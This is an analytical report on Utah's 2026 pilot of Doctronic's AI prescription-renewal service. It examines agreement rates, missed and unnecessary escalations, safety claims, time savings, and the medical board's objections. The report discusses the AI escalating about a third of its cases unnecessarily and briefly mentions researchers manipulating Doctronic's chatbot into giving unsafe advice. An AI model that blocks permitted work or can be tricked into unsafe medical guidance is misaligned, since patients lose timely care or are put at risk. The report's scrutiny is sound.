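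The numbers give this argument some support. Under the same assumption about strictness, two physicians would disagree on about 12 of the 100 renewals, six in each direction, while the first physician disagreed with the AI on nine. The AI's recommendations may therefore match a typical Doctronic physician's decisions about as closely as another Doctronic physician's would.

The 97% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often at least one of two doctors would have accepted the AI's recommendation. A single doctor looking at 100 renewals would approve 91 of them, but many people would assume that "97% agreement with human doctors" means the doctor would approve 97.

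### What the physicians could judge

The physicians had only the information the AI had gathered. If the AI and a physician both approved an unsafe renewal because neither knew about the patient's kidney disease, the renewal would appear in the data sheet as a success. The agreement rate therefore mostly measures the AI's judgment, and is a much weaker measure of whether the AI had the information it needed.

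The cases in which the first physician held back suggest that missing information was a real problem. The physicians asked for lab results when they saw that these were missing, but they had no way of knowing about a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned.

As in Doctronic's earlier study of 500 patients, the physicians reviewed an answer the AI had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also worked for a company that wanted the pilot to succeed. But a physician who approves a renewal in Phase 1 takes some professional responsibility for it, which is a good reason to read it carefully. The data can't show which influence was stronger.

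The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary renewals. A clinic's doctors might approve more or less than 91% of the renewals their colleagues authorized, so it's difficult to say whether the AI did better or worse than the system it might replace.

### How many problem cases did the AI catch?

A more useful measure of safety is how often the AI recognized requests that needed a doctor's attention. The data sheet doesn't give this rate directly, but its percentages are enough to estimate it.

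Of the 100 typical requests, the AI correctly escalated about 19 and recommended renewal in another 6.5 where the first physician wanted more information. By the first physician's standard, about 26 requests needed attention, and the AI escalated three-quarters of them (19.3 ÷ 25.8 ≈ 75%). If only the renewals that neither physician approved count as misses, the share rises to about 90% (19.3 ÷ 21.5).

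The choice between 91% and 97% therefore matters, even though the figures are close, because the AI missed a quarter of the requests that needed attention in one case and a tenth in the other.

The AI still did much better than a system that approved everything would have. The physicians would have renewed about 74% of the 100 requests, counting the 65.5% they approved at first review and the 8.7% they thought the AI had escalated unnecessarily. An AI that recommended every renewal would therefore have agreed with them about 74% of the time, compared with 91% for Doctronic's.

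Unnecessary escalations are less worrying than missed problems, because the patient still gets to see a doctor. But they slow the service and take up physicians' time. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it eliminated every unnecessary escalation without making any other mistakes, the AI would recommend 81 renewals out of 100 instead of 72.

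A less cautious AI would probably also approve some requests that it now escalates correctly. The Office seemed aware of this. According to TechTarget, it wrote in the data sheet that reducing overcaution would improve access in the long term, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen". Any such change would also make the May figures less representative of the system, since they come from the more cautious version.

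### Why did the AI complete so few requests?

On October 22, 2026, the Utah public radio station KUER published a second set of figures from Doctronic's reports to the state, covering January through September. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained the figures. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or less than 26%.

This is hard to reconcile with the data sheet. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of 2,317 requests, it would have made about 1,670 recommendations. Leaving out every renewal that the first physician didn't approve would still leave about 1,520, so the physicians' objections can't explain the gap.

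Nonalgorithmic didn't give a reason for the low number. The most likely explanation is that the 72% covers only requests that reached a decision by the AI, while the 2,317 includes everyone who started the process. If 600 renewals were 72% of the AI's decisions, the AI made about 830 decisions, and nearly 1,500 requests ended before reaching one.

A request could end early for many reasons. A patient might decline to show identification, upload a blurred photo of the label, or have a prescription under a former surname. Some people may have wanted a medicine that wasn't on the list, or tried the service out of curiosity after seeing it in the news. The published figures don't include how many requests ended for each reason.

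The AI may also have started escalating more often after May, when the Office proposed stricter checks for several drugs and more effort to obtain patients' records. But this could explain the whole gap only if the change was very sharp. For example, if the AI completed 72% of 400 requests in the first five months, it would have completed at most 312 of the remaining 1,917, or about 16%.

The second set of figures also included 13 renewals with safety concerns, where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. This fits the data sheet fairly well. If these are the same kind of case as the 3% that neither physician approved, there would be about 430 recommended renewals in total, or between 370 and 520 allowing for rounding. That is consistent with "fewer than 600" and suggests the AI's performance didn't change dramatically after May.

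The two sources describe these cases differently, though. According to the data sheet, a physician who didn't approve a renewal had asked for more information, which sounds like a paperwork problem. Nonalgorithmic described the 13 renewals as "flagged for safety concerns". Both could be accurate, since a doctor might ask for a kidney test because the drug could be dangerous without one. But someone who read only the May figures might not realize that some of the disagreements were about safety.

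The 2,317 requests may also have come from far fewer patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" and that many people came back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Some patients may also have tried several times to renew the same prescription.

### What "no serious safety incidents" means

About three months after the service went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic has since said that its results show no adverse events. This claim is broader, because in medicine "adverse events" usually covers any harm during treatment, including minor side effects.

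Even if nobody was harmed, 600 renewals are too few to rule out a fairly high rate of serious harm. As with the hallucinations in Doctronic's earlier study, finding no cases only sets an upper limit on the rate, here about 1 in 200. At that rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 600 renewals (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). Dividing 3 by the number of renewals gives roughly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

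If 1 in 200 renewals caused a serious injury, 100,000 renewals would cause 500. That would be alarming for a service that hopes to handle routine renewals for many people. Nothing suggests that the real rate is that high, but the pilot was too small to rule it out.

The Office's statement covered even fewer renewals. If the pace was steady, the AI completed at most about 200 in the first three months, which would rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 renewals. Repeat users weaken the evidence further. If 600 renewals went to 300 patients, the upper limit would be about 1 in 100 patients.

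These calculations assume that every injury would have been reported, which is unlikely. Doctronic must tell the state about harm it learns of, and patients can complain to the Office. But a patient whose kidneys slowly got worse might not connect this with a renewal three months earlier, and hospital doctors might not know an AI was involved. If only one serious injury in ten were reported, zero reports from 600 renewals would be compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 20.

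The claim of no adverse events is a little surprising, because several hundred renewals of heart, diabetes and psychiatric medicines would normally be followed by at least a few side effects, whoever approved them. If Doctronic recorded none, it may have counted only events that someone reported and blamed on the renewal. A systematic search would involve contacting patients a few weeks later and comparing them with similar patients who renewed through their own doctors.

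Physicians also reviewed the renewals before they reached the pharmacy, so the safety record reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians. It doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had worked alone. The 13 renewals with safety concerns are better evidence of that. They make up at least 1 in 46 of the renewals the AI completed, if the AI's total includes them. Not all of them would have caused harm, but without the earlier review they could have reached the pharmacy before any physician saw a problem.

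Some evidence suggests that the early disagreements were not very dangerous. Doctronic rated them for the Office using a published framework for medical risk, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more informative than a count of injuries because they include mistakes that physicians caught in time. But the analysis was Doctronic's own and covered only the first two monthly reports.

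An outside red team also reported to the Office that it had found possible vulnerabilities when users acted adversarially, such as by trying to trick the AI. The Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits would stop the AI from dispensing controlled substances without authorization. This is reassuring about honest patients, but some people will lie to a renewal service to get a drug.

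By May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had written that the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", a more cautious assessment than the phrase "no serious safety incidents" might suggest. One of its reasons was that the people who chose to use the service may not be typical of patients who need renewals.

Results from the pilot's first users may not hold for the wider public. People who are comfortable with an online chatbot may be younger and healthier than average, which would make the AI look safer than it is. But the service also appeals to people with no regular doctor, who may have conditions that nobody has checked for years. The Office didn't know which group was larger, so it isn't clear which way the mix of users would affect the results.

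### The outside review

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes criticism from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that the pilot had no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. But by about August 2026, the Office had started an independent review of Doctronic's data, according to Fierce Healthcare.

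Nonalgorithmic wrote in November that 10 volunteer clinicians were reviewing the renewals, rather than an official auditor. This is an improvement on having only Doctronic's physicians check the AI. The workload should also be manageable. If split equally, 600 renewals would be 60 per volunteer, and escalated requests might raise that to about 80.

The review's usefulness will depend on its design, which the state doesn't appear to have published. The volunteers could correct the problem with the second opinions by judging a random sample of all the AI's decisions, including those that Doctronic's physicians approved, ideally without seeing anyone else's verdict. But if they have only the information that the AI collected, they will miss any undisclosed illnesses or test results that Doctronic's physicians missed.

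Finding those would require the patients' full medical records. Finding injuries would require following up with the patients, a much larger job for 10 volunteers. Even a very favorable review of the AI's decisions would therefore not show whether any patients were harmed.

In October 2026, Utah began a broader push for AI in healthcare, with new clinical pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of the state's major health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Outside evaluation could produce better evidence than a company's reports about itself, but it doesn't seem to have produced any results on Doctronic's renewals so far.

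Doctronic also planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*. A study of the renewals would be particularly useful if it reported the number of patients, why requests ended early, and what happened to people after they got their medicine. No such study appears to have come out yet.

### Has the AI started working without prior review?

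Fierce Healthcare reported around August 2026 that the pilot was still in Phase 1, which is the most recent clear statement of its stage. Neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have announced a move to Phase 2 since then. Nonalgorithmic described all three phases in November but did not say which one the pilot had reached.

In July 2026, a physician still had to approve each renewal, though some news coverage makes the system sound more independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month that the AI could renew a prescription and forward it to a nearby pharmacy if it found no problems, which is how the service is supposed to work eventually.

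The published results don't cover any known period of autonomous renewal. If the pilot moved to Phase 2 and the May rates stayed the same, 1,000 renewals would include about 90 for which the first physician would have wanted more information, and about 30 that neither physician would have approved. Physicians would still review these renewals, but patients might already have collected the medicine.

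## Do the renewals save time and relieve clinicians, as Doctronic says?

An AI renewal is probably quick for patients whose requests go through, although neither Doctronic nor the state appears to have published measured times. There is no good evidence yet that the service relieves clinicians, and in Phase 1 it has probably given physicians slightly more to review. The death and cost figures that the company cites cover everyone in the country who doesn't take medicine as prescribed, and faster renewals could help only some of those people.

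### How quick is a renewal?

The Utah Department of Commerce announced in January that patients could renew prescriptions "in minutes, anytime". Pain News Network's *Utah Launches AI-Powered Prescription Refills* reported that the process would take less than five minutes. On its web page for patients, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), Doctronic lists five steps, from checking that the patient is in Utah to sending the prescription to the pharmacy, and promises that "the whole process takes just a few minutes".

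Pavelle gave a longer time to Nolan (2026) in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, saying that getting from the first message to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy "almost always takes less than 30 minutes".

These claims are compatible if the few minutes cover only the time patients spend proving who they are and answering the AI's questions. In Phase 1, a physician must then approve the request. But Doctronic's web page includes the pharmacy step in the few minutes, which would leave the physician almost no time to read the case.

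Pavelle's figure of 30 minutes is easier to believe, because he has said that Doctronic keeps Utah-licensed doctors on call at all times, and one of them could approve a simple request soon after it arrives. But he gave the figure less than a month after the service went live, so it can't have come from many renewals, and he didn't give an average or a number of cases. The agreement with the state doesn't require Doctronic to measure the time from request to pharmacy until Phase 3.

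Both claims also leave out the people whose requests don't go through. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed only about a quarter of the requests it received from January through September. An average of completed renewals wouldn't include the time lost by someone who spends ten minutes on the identity check and then gives up, or by a patient who has to wait for a doctor because the AI escalated the request.

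### Quicker than what?

Doctronic usually compares its service with waiting for an appointment. In *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills* (2026), the company writes that getting a refill "often means scheduling an appointment weeks out". It puts the average wait for a primary care doctor at 26 days nationally and more than 45 days in some cities.

The 26-day figure comes from a survey of appointments for new patients in major cities, according to Medical Economics. Most people renewing a prescription are not new patients, since someone has already prescribed the medicine. Many don't need an appointment, as Doctronic told the state in its proposal.

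For these patients, Doctronic's speed should be compared with the time a clinic takes to answer a message. Pavelle came closer to this when he told Managed Healthcare Executive that the service attracted people who had run out of medicine and waited "days for a refill". If an ordinary request takes two days, a 30-minute renewal is still much faster, but it saves about two days rather than 26. The saving may not matter to someone who asks a week before the tablets run out. If the clinic can't be reached, Utah's emergency rule may let the pharmacist supply another 30 days.

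The longer comparison is reasonable for people who have no regular doctor, or whose doctor has retired or insists on seeing them first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had such patients in mind when it wrote in its May memorandum that the wait for a new-patient appointment in Utah can be weeks or months, and that an AI renewal could reduce it to minutes. The Office listed this among the pilot's "prospective" benefits, which it still had to evaluate.

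Even these patients can also quickly get a prescription through a video visit, for which Doctronic reports an average wait of about five minutes. Compared with that, the AI may save them only a few minutes, and the larger saving is the $39 fee.

### Where the work goes

The state's announcement described the AI as "easing administrative burdens on clinicians". In theory, if the AI renews a prescription, the clinic that wrote it never gets the request, and the pharmacist doesn't have to chase the clinic for an answer.

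Patients without a regular doctor may gain the most from the service, but renewing their prescriptions doesn't reduce clinics' work, because their requests weren't going to a clinic. The pilot will therefore relieve clinics less if more of its renewals go to these patients.

For patients who do have a doctor, Phase 1 moves the work to another clinician. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work", but a Doctronic physician was reviewing every renewal. That physician may be just as busy as the one who would have handled the request.

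In the pilot's May results, the AI escalated 28 of every 100 requests. A physician looked at all 100, and a second physician looked at the 6 or 7 recommended renewals that the first hadn't approved. The table compares this rough count with those for a clinic where one clinician looks at each request once, and for the later phases, assuming the AI keeps escalating at the same rate.

| Setting | Reviews before the prescription goes out | Reviews afterwards | Total per 100 requests |
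|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clinic | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Phase 1 | About 106 | 0 | About 106 |
| Phase 2, without second opinions | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Phase 3 | 28 | 4–7 | 32–35 |

By this count, physicians wouldn't do noticeably less reviewing until Phase 3.

The number of reviews isn't the same as the time they take. Approving an ordinary renewal may take a clinician a couple of minutes, while a patient whose request the AI escalates can have a video visit. Suppose an ordinary approval takes two minutes, so that 100 of them take 200. In Phase 3, the sampled reviews would take up to 14 minutes. If every escalated patient had a visit, the result would depend on the length of the visits:

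- At 4 minutes each, the 28 visits would take 112 minutes, for a total of about 126.
- At 15 minutes each, they would take 420 minutes, for a total of about 434.

Those are the two speeds Oskowitz has given for Doctronic's physicians and for ordinary telehealth. On these assumptions, the AI would save physicians time only if the average visit lasted less than about six and a half minutes. The real result might be better for Doctronic, because a physician may settle some escalations without a visit, and ordinary clinics also ask some patients to come in. But the example shows that an AI can handle most requests and still save little time if the ones it passes on take much longer than the ones it keeps. Doctronic doesn't appear to have published how long its physicians spend on either kind of request.

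The service has also been too small to make much difference to Utah's clinics. Its founders told Nolan in January that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use it in the first year, but the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026. If each had saved the patient's clinic five minutes, the total would be about 50 hours, or a little over an hour a week across the state.

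Other work may offset some of that saving. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that Doctronic doesn't alert a patient's own doctor to a renewal and leaves it to patients to mention it. The company does send the information to Surescripts, so a doctor whose records system is connected can find it. A doctor who hasn't seen it may have to work out at the next appointment who renewed what. The health policy researcher Michelle Mello pointed out in the commentary summarized by Stanford FSI that a patient who skips an appointment also misses a chance for preventive care.

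### What the state knows about the benefits

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it "does not yet have robust evidence on benefits". It had planned most of the relevant measurements for later phases, after establishing that the service was safe. The same update said that the AI "could lighten clinician workload", which is more cautious wording than in the January announcement.

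The Office did have anecdotes from people who said the service worked in several languages and at any hour, responded immediately, and sometimes took a more thorough medical history. Some pharmacists found it convenient when a patient needed a new authorization. These advantages are believable, and a patient who speaks little English might value the choice of languages a great deal. But the Office didn't say how many people gave this feedback, and people who write to a state agency about a pilot may not be typical users.

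The results released since then, in May and October, cover how often the AI approved requests, how often physicians agreed, and whether any renewals raised safety concerns. As reported, they don't include waiting times, clinicians' hours or whether patients took more of their medicine. In January, the Department of Commerce said the pilot "is tracking" all of these.

It makes sense to check safety before measuring the benefits, since renewing the wrong medicine quickly doesn't help patients. But the state and the company described the benefits in the present tense before anyone had measured them.

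### The 125,000 deaths and $100 billion

Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that medication non-adherence causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs the healthcare system $100 billion. Oskowitz put the cost at "over $100 billion" in the state's announcement. Managed Healthcare Executive attributed the cost figure to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The Office repeated both figures in its May memorandum, citing "peer-reviewed literature", but described them more carefully. It wrote that researchers had estimated non-adherence to be "associated with" about 125,000 deaths, and gave the cost as $100–300 billion. The threefold range suggests that nobody knows the cost very precisely. "Associated with" is more careful than "caused by" because people who don't take their medicine may be poorer, sicker or more depressed than those who do, so some of them might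 have died anyway.

A more basic problem is that non-adherence includes every reason for not taking a medicine. People may forget, stop because of side effects, or feel fine and decide they don't need it. A faster renewal doesn't help someone who already has the medicine but isn't taking it.

Pavelle puts the part that Doctronic could help with at about 30%, but he has described that 30% in two different ways. In March, he told Managed Healthcare Executive that it was due to people's "inability to get their prescription renewed". In the later interview with Fierce Healthcare, he attributed it to "friction in the system" and gave running out of refills and being unable to afford the medicine as two of "lots of reasons". Neither article gives a source for the number.

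The second description covers much more than renewals. Doctronic's AI can't make a medicine cheaper, because the patient still pays the pharmacy the usual price. If the 30% includes people who can't afford their tablets, quicker renewals could help only a smaller share, and Pavelle hasn't said how much smaller.

The full 30% would come to 37,500 deaths and $30 billion nationally. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so its share would be around 375 deaths and $300 million a year. That would be a serious problem, but it is the most the service could prevent, even if it removed every kind of friction for everyone in the state.

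Estimating what the renewals have prevented so far requires knowing how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and for how long. If one in ten of 600 renewals prevented a two-week gap, that would be 60 gaps. The benefit would also depend heavily on which medicines people renewed. Most two-week gaps in taking a cholesterol tablet probably do little harm, but a gap in taking a blood thinner could cause a stroke.

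Other versions of the claim go further. Doctronic writes on its Utah page, without giving a source, that one of the most common reasons for missed doses is that people "can't get a renewal in time". Lead with AI, a podcast that interviewed Pavelle, advertised the episode by saying that 150,000 Americans die every year because they can't get refills. Pavelle's own number was lower, and he had described being unable to get refills as only part of the problem.

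Doctronic may be able to produce better evidence fairly cheaply, because it already retrieves each patient's dispensing record. If a patient collected 90 daily tablets on March 1, the last would be due on May 29. If they didn't collect the next bottle until June 13, they probably went two weeks without the drug. Doctronic could compare such gaps before and after patients started using the service, and with gaps among similar patients who didn't use it. This would show whether the service helped patients get their tablets on time, though not whether they took them.

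### The 80% of "medication activity"

The state's unsourced figure of 80% makes the potential market for AI renewals sound enormous, but it probably counts ordinary refills.

A patient prescribed 90 tablets, taken once a day, with three refills collects four bottles a year but needs only one renewal. The other three bottles need no new approval, so an AI that speeds up approvals makes no difference to them. If most long-term prescriptions worked like this, repeat supplies could easily make up 80% of what pharmacies hand out, while renewals made up only about a quarter.

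Even an accurate count of renewals wouldn't show how many were late, how much work they caused, or how many patients missed doses while they waited.

### Was it the first AI to prescribe?

The Department of Commerce announced in January that Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". The next day, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) described prescriptions "filled by a bot rather than a doctor". Pharmacists fill prescriptions, so Axios presumably meant "written". Nolan opened her article with "no doctor required", and The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* reported that people could renew "without any input or review from an actual doctor".

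That wasn't true of the service at the time. Both Nolan and the Tribune explained further down that a doctor would review at least the first 250 renewals. In an April 21 letter to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce confirmed that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Deseret News (2026) reported that month that the pilot had not yet met the conditions for leaving Phase 1.

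The headlines described what the agreement would allow later. The announcement's other description, that the AI would "participate" in the decision, was more accurate, but "first AI to legally prescribe" makes a much easier headline.

Doctronic has less excuse for this than journalists writing on deadline, because it has described the physicians' role differently to different audiences. When the medical board called for the pilot's suspension in April, the company stressed "physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase", in a statement quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). But on its Utah page, updated on July 23, it told patients that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal". The pilot was still in Phase 1 at about that time, so a physician did need to approve each one.

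Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait*, the sales page for the service, includes both messages. Near the top, it advertises the refills as "Doctor-reviewed and audited". Further down, it repeats the sentence about not needing a physician's approval. A charitable reading is that the company wrote that sentence for the finished service and put it online too early.

Both pages also answer the question of whether the service is safe by citing the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans from Doctronic's study of urgent care visits. By July the company had a figure for actual renewals, the 91% from the pilot, but didn't use it on either page.

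Under the signed agreement posted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic needs the Office's written approval to mention the agreement in advertising or promotional material. Neither side appears to have published any approvals, so it isn't clear whether the Office checked these pages.

### Should anyone call it an "AI doctor"?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to the term "AI doctor". In *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice*, Robert Steinbrook, a physician who directs the group's health research, argued that the term misleads consumers because the AI is software, not a licensed professional. He also objected to the chatbot's invitation to talk to it "just like your regular doctor". He repeated the argument in July, when the company was calling itself "the world's #1 AI doctor", and added that the term "debases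 the meaning of the word 'doctor'" (Steinbrook, 2026, *Outrage of the Month*).

Doctronic must tell users of the renewal service at the start that it is AI, so few are likely to think they are chatting with a human. They are more likely to assume that the AI has a doctor's training or answers to a licensing board as a doctor does. Calling it an "AI doctor" doesn't correct that impression. The podcast that interviewed Pavelle even called Doctronic "The First Licensed AI Doctor", although Utah hasn't licensed it as one.

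The disclaimer at the bottom of Doctronic's sales page supports Steinbrook. In it, the company states that Doctronic is "not a licensed doctor, does not practice medicine". That warning makes sense for the chatbot but is odd on a page for prescription renewals, because the company needed relief from Utah's rules on unlicensed practice to offer them.

The founders don't seem to have answered the objection to the name directly, but they have defended the program. In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* (Pavelle and Oskowitz, 2026), they point out that healthcare takes up 18% of the US economy and that this share has risen for four decades. They argue that continuing with a system that doesn't work can be riskier than trying something new. That is a reason to test AI renewals, but Utah could run the same test with a product called a prescription assistant.

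Steinbrook also doubts that physician review means much, because he expects clinicians to approve whatever the software recommends. The AI would then make most of the decisions in practice.

The pilot's results only partly support him. The first physician did not approve 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, and physicians thought 31% of its escalations were unnecessary, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. But the results don't show how closely they read the 91% they approved. This complicates Doctronic's promise to relieve clinicians, because review adds little safety unless physicians check each renewal carefully, and careful checking saves them little time.

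## Why do doctors object to the pilot, and what is the reply?

Utah's medical board objects that renewing a prescription is a medical decision and that the state launched the pilot without consulting the board. State officials reply that a physician still approves every renewal and that ordinary clinics often renew prescriptions with little information too. The board's clinical argument is fairly weak for many of the medicines on Doctronic's list, but strong for a few, such as blood thinners.

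### The medical board's letter

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, "pending further discussion". The Associated Press story on ABC News dates the letter to March, perhaps a mix-up with that month's meeting, where board members questioned Boyd.

The signers were eight physicians and three physician assistants. Judging by the membership listed in the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May 21, the only members who didn't sign were one physician and the board's two public representatives.

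The board complained that it had learned of the agreement "only after its implementation". Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues found out from the news. When they asked about it, he said, the answer was essentially "you don't have a say in it".

The board's clinical argument was that "each refill requires reassessment". A clinician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the medicine is working, and whether the patient has side effects or has started another drug that interacts with it. Without this, patients could stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The board didn't name any medicine or describe any case of harm from the pilot.

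At the March meeting, several members had gone further and said the pilot was essentially practicing medicine without a license, according to KUER. They also learned that individual physicians couldn't opt out, because Boyd considered using Doctronic the patient's choice. Smith said he was afraid that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

### The state's reply

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the licensing division, answered the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce published their letter, which responded to the board's main points as follows:

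| The board's point | The state's reply |
|---|---|
| The state should have consulted the board before the launch | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot beforehand, and the state adopted many of the changes they suggested |
| Each renewal needs a clinical reassessment | The AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and whether the medicine works, and it escalates complex cases |
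| Patients may stay on the wrong treatment for a long time | Patients must see a clinician at regular intervals |
| "Financial motivations" overrode patient safety | The state has no interest in any company's financial results |
| The state should suspend the pilot | A physician reviews every renewal in Phase 1, so the pilot is already operating "safely at the standard of care" |

The officials also wrote that the board's letter should have come out of a public meeting, and that doing business elsewhere sidestepped the intent of Utah's open meetings law. In a statement to KUER, the department attributed the board's concerns to "misperceptions" and said state law didn't require anyone to consult the board.

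The reply about consultation is incomplete. Boyd and Steinagel didn't name the medical professionals or report their overall conclusions, and the department didn't immediately answer KUER's questions about them. The Associated Press later reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program.

The officials gave a better reason for refusing to suspend the pilot, which was that it meets the standard of care because a physician approves every renewal. But that reason applies only to Phase 1, and it is also an argument for keeping the physician. The officials answered that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to Phase 2, when a physician would review renewals soon after the AI issued them.

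Doctronic responded that it was "participating in the process as designed". In the blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Pavelle and Oskowitz wrote, "We'll earn the right to operate fully autonomously by proving that we should." They also argued that the AI doesn't have to be perfect, only safer than a system in which patients go without medicine because they can't get a timely renewal. That is a fair test for patients who would otherwise go without, but for patients whose clinic would have renewed the prescription a day or two later, the AI has to be as safe as the clinic.

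### From the letter to a working group

The board addressed the complaint about open meetings on May 21 by ratifying the letter at a public meeting. The vote was unanimous, with both public members present, though neither had signed the letter in April. They explained why later in the meeting, but the minutes don't record their reasons.

The board then held a special meeting on AI on June 18. James Sutton, a physician assistant who had signed the letter, objected that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this", according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day. Representatives of the national Federation of State Medical Boards said their guidance treated AI as a tool to assist clinicians. They had no guidance for AI that works autonomously.

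The main result was that the board set up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the Office. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides for the board, lists the group's proposed tasks as reviewing what each AI system would be allowed to do, examining the evidence of its competence, and making recommendations to the board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for September 17 included an update on the group's work, so the group was still active then.

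The board can now comment on new pilots before they start. In its slides for the board, the State of Utah asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. But the board's role is still advisory, and the state never suspended Doctronic's pilot.

The state's tone toward the board has changed more than the board's powers have. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now calls its exchange with the board "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem" and says the board is well placed to point out where a pilot's oversight is weak.

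### Does every renewal need a reassessment?

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, made a fuller version of the clinical argument in a letter to the board on June 25. The argument depends on three claims:

1. Patients' health and treatment change between renewals.
2. A renewal gives a clinician a chance to notice the change.
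3. The AI lacks the information it would need to notice.

Both sides accept that a patient's health can change during treatment. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave several examples, including a patient who becomes pregnant while taking a drug that can harm a fetus, and a patient who is diagnosed with bipolar disorder while taking an antidepressant such as sertraline, which can trigger mania in people with the disorder.

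But not every refill needs a reassessment. A doctor who prescribes 90 daily tablets with three refills already lets the patient take them for about a year without one. The board may have meant renewals, since it used "refill" for both, and a yearly check is a much more reasonable demand. But Doctronic's renewals last at most 90 days, so a patient who relied on the service would answer its questions at least four times a year, which is more often than many clinics check on their patients.

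The claim about noticing changes is harder to settle. The American College of Physicians wrote that a refill request can be an important chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication from the medicine. The Office replies that clinics often waste this chance by working through a queue of requests with little review. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects and new illnesses might notice more of these problems.

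But the Office's comparison weakens its case. In the same memorandum, it acknowledged that such queues contribute to medication errors when patients move between providers, and it cited evidence of prescription discrepancies when emergency clinicians rely on a dispensing record or the patient's memory. It would be a fairly modest defense to show that the AI is no worse than practices known to cause errors, and nobody has yet compared them directly. A clinician working through a queue can at least open the patient's chart if something looks odd.

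Pharmacists' emergency supplies are a poor comparison too, because they only cover a gap until the patient can reach a prescriber. Telehealth is much closer to Doctronic's service. A remote clinician who renews a stranger's prescription often has no records from the patient's previous doctor either. If Utah accepts this from a human, missing records can't be the whole objection to the AI. The remaining differences are that the human is a licensed professional, may notice something by talking to the patient, and is accountable for the decision.

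Whether the AI has enough information depends on what has changed in the patient's health. Patients can usually report a cough, dizziness or unusual bruising if the AI asks. They can't feel their potassium rising, and they may not notice their kidneys slowly getting worse. Blood tests show those changes, but the AI may not have the results because the pilot probably doesn't require patients to share their records.

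Smith told the board in May that a patient may omit part of their medical history, intentionally or by accident, and that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it gets. A human doctor can miss the same omission, but an examination or an old chart may reveal it.

Outside security researchers reported this spring that they had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving unsafe medical advice, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). But the renewal service has some separate safeguards, and the Office judged that these substantially limit the risk of harm to typical users.

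The clinical argument is therefore strongest for medicines that can become dangerous because of a change the patient can't feel.

### The disputed drugs

In a May memorandum, the Office wrote that Doctronic's list excludes drugs "requiring routine laboratory monitoring". But in the same memorandum it proposed new restrictions on several medicines on the list, including blood tests for some. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these medicines.

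| Medicine | Main use | What the Office proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Preventing blood clots | Ask about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before each renewal; limit the first supply to 30 days; require a physician visit around day 90 and twice a year after that; keep current lab results on file |
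| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | Inflammation | Never renew short courses autonomously; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone | High blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

**Flecainide** steadies an irregular heartbeat by slowing electrical signals in the heart. If the heart is damaged, for example by a heart attack, the drug can cause a more dangerous rhythm and even death. A patient might take it safely for years and then develop heart disease that makes it unsafe.

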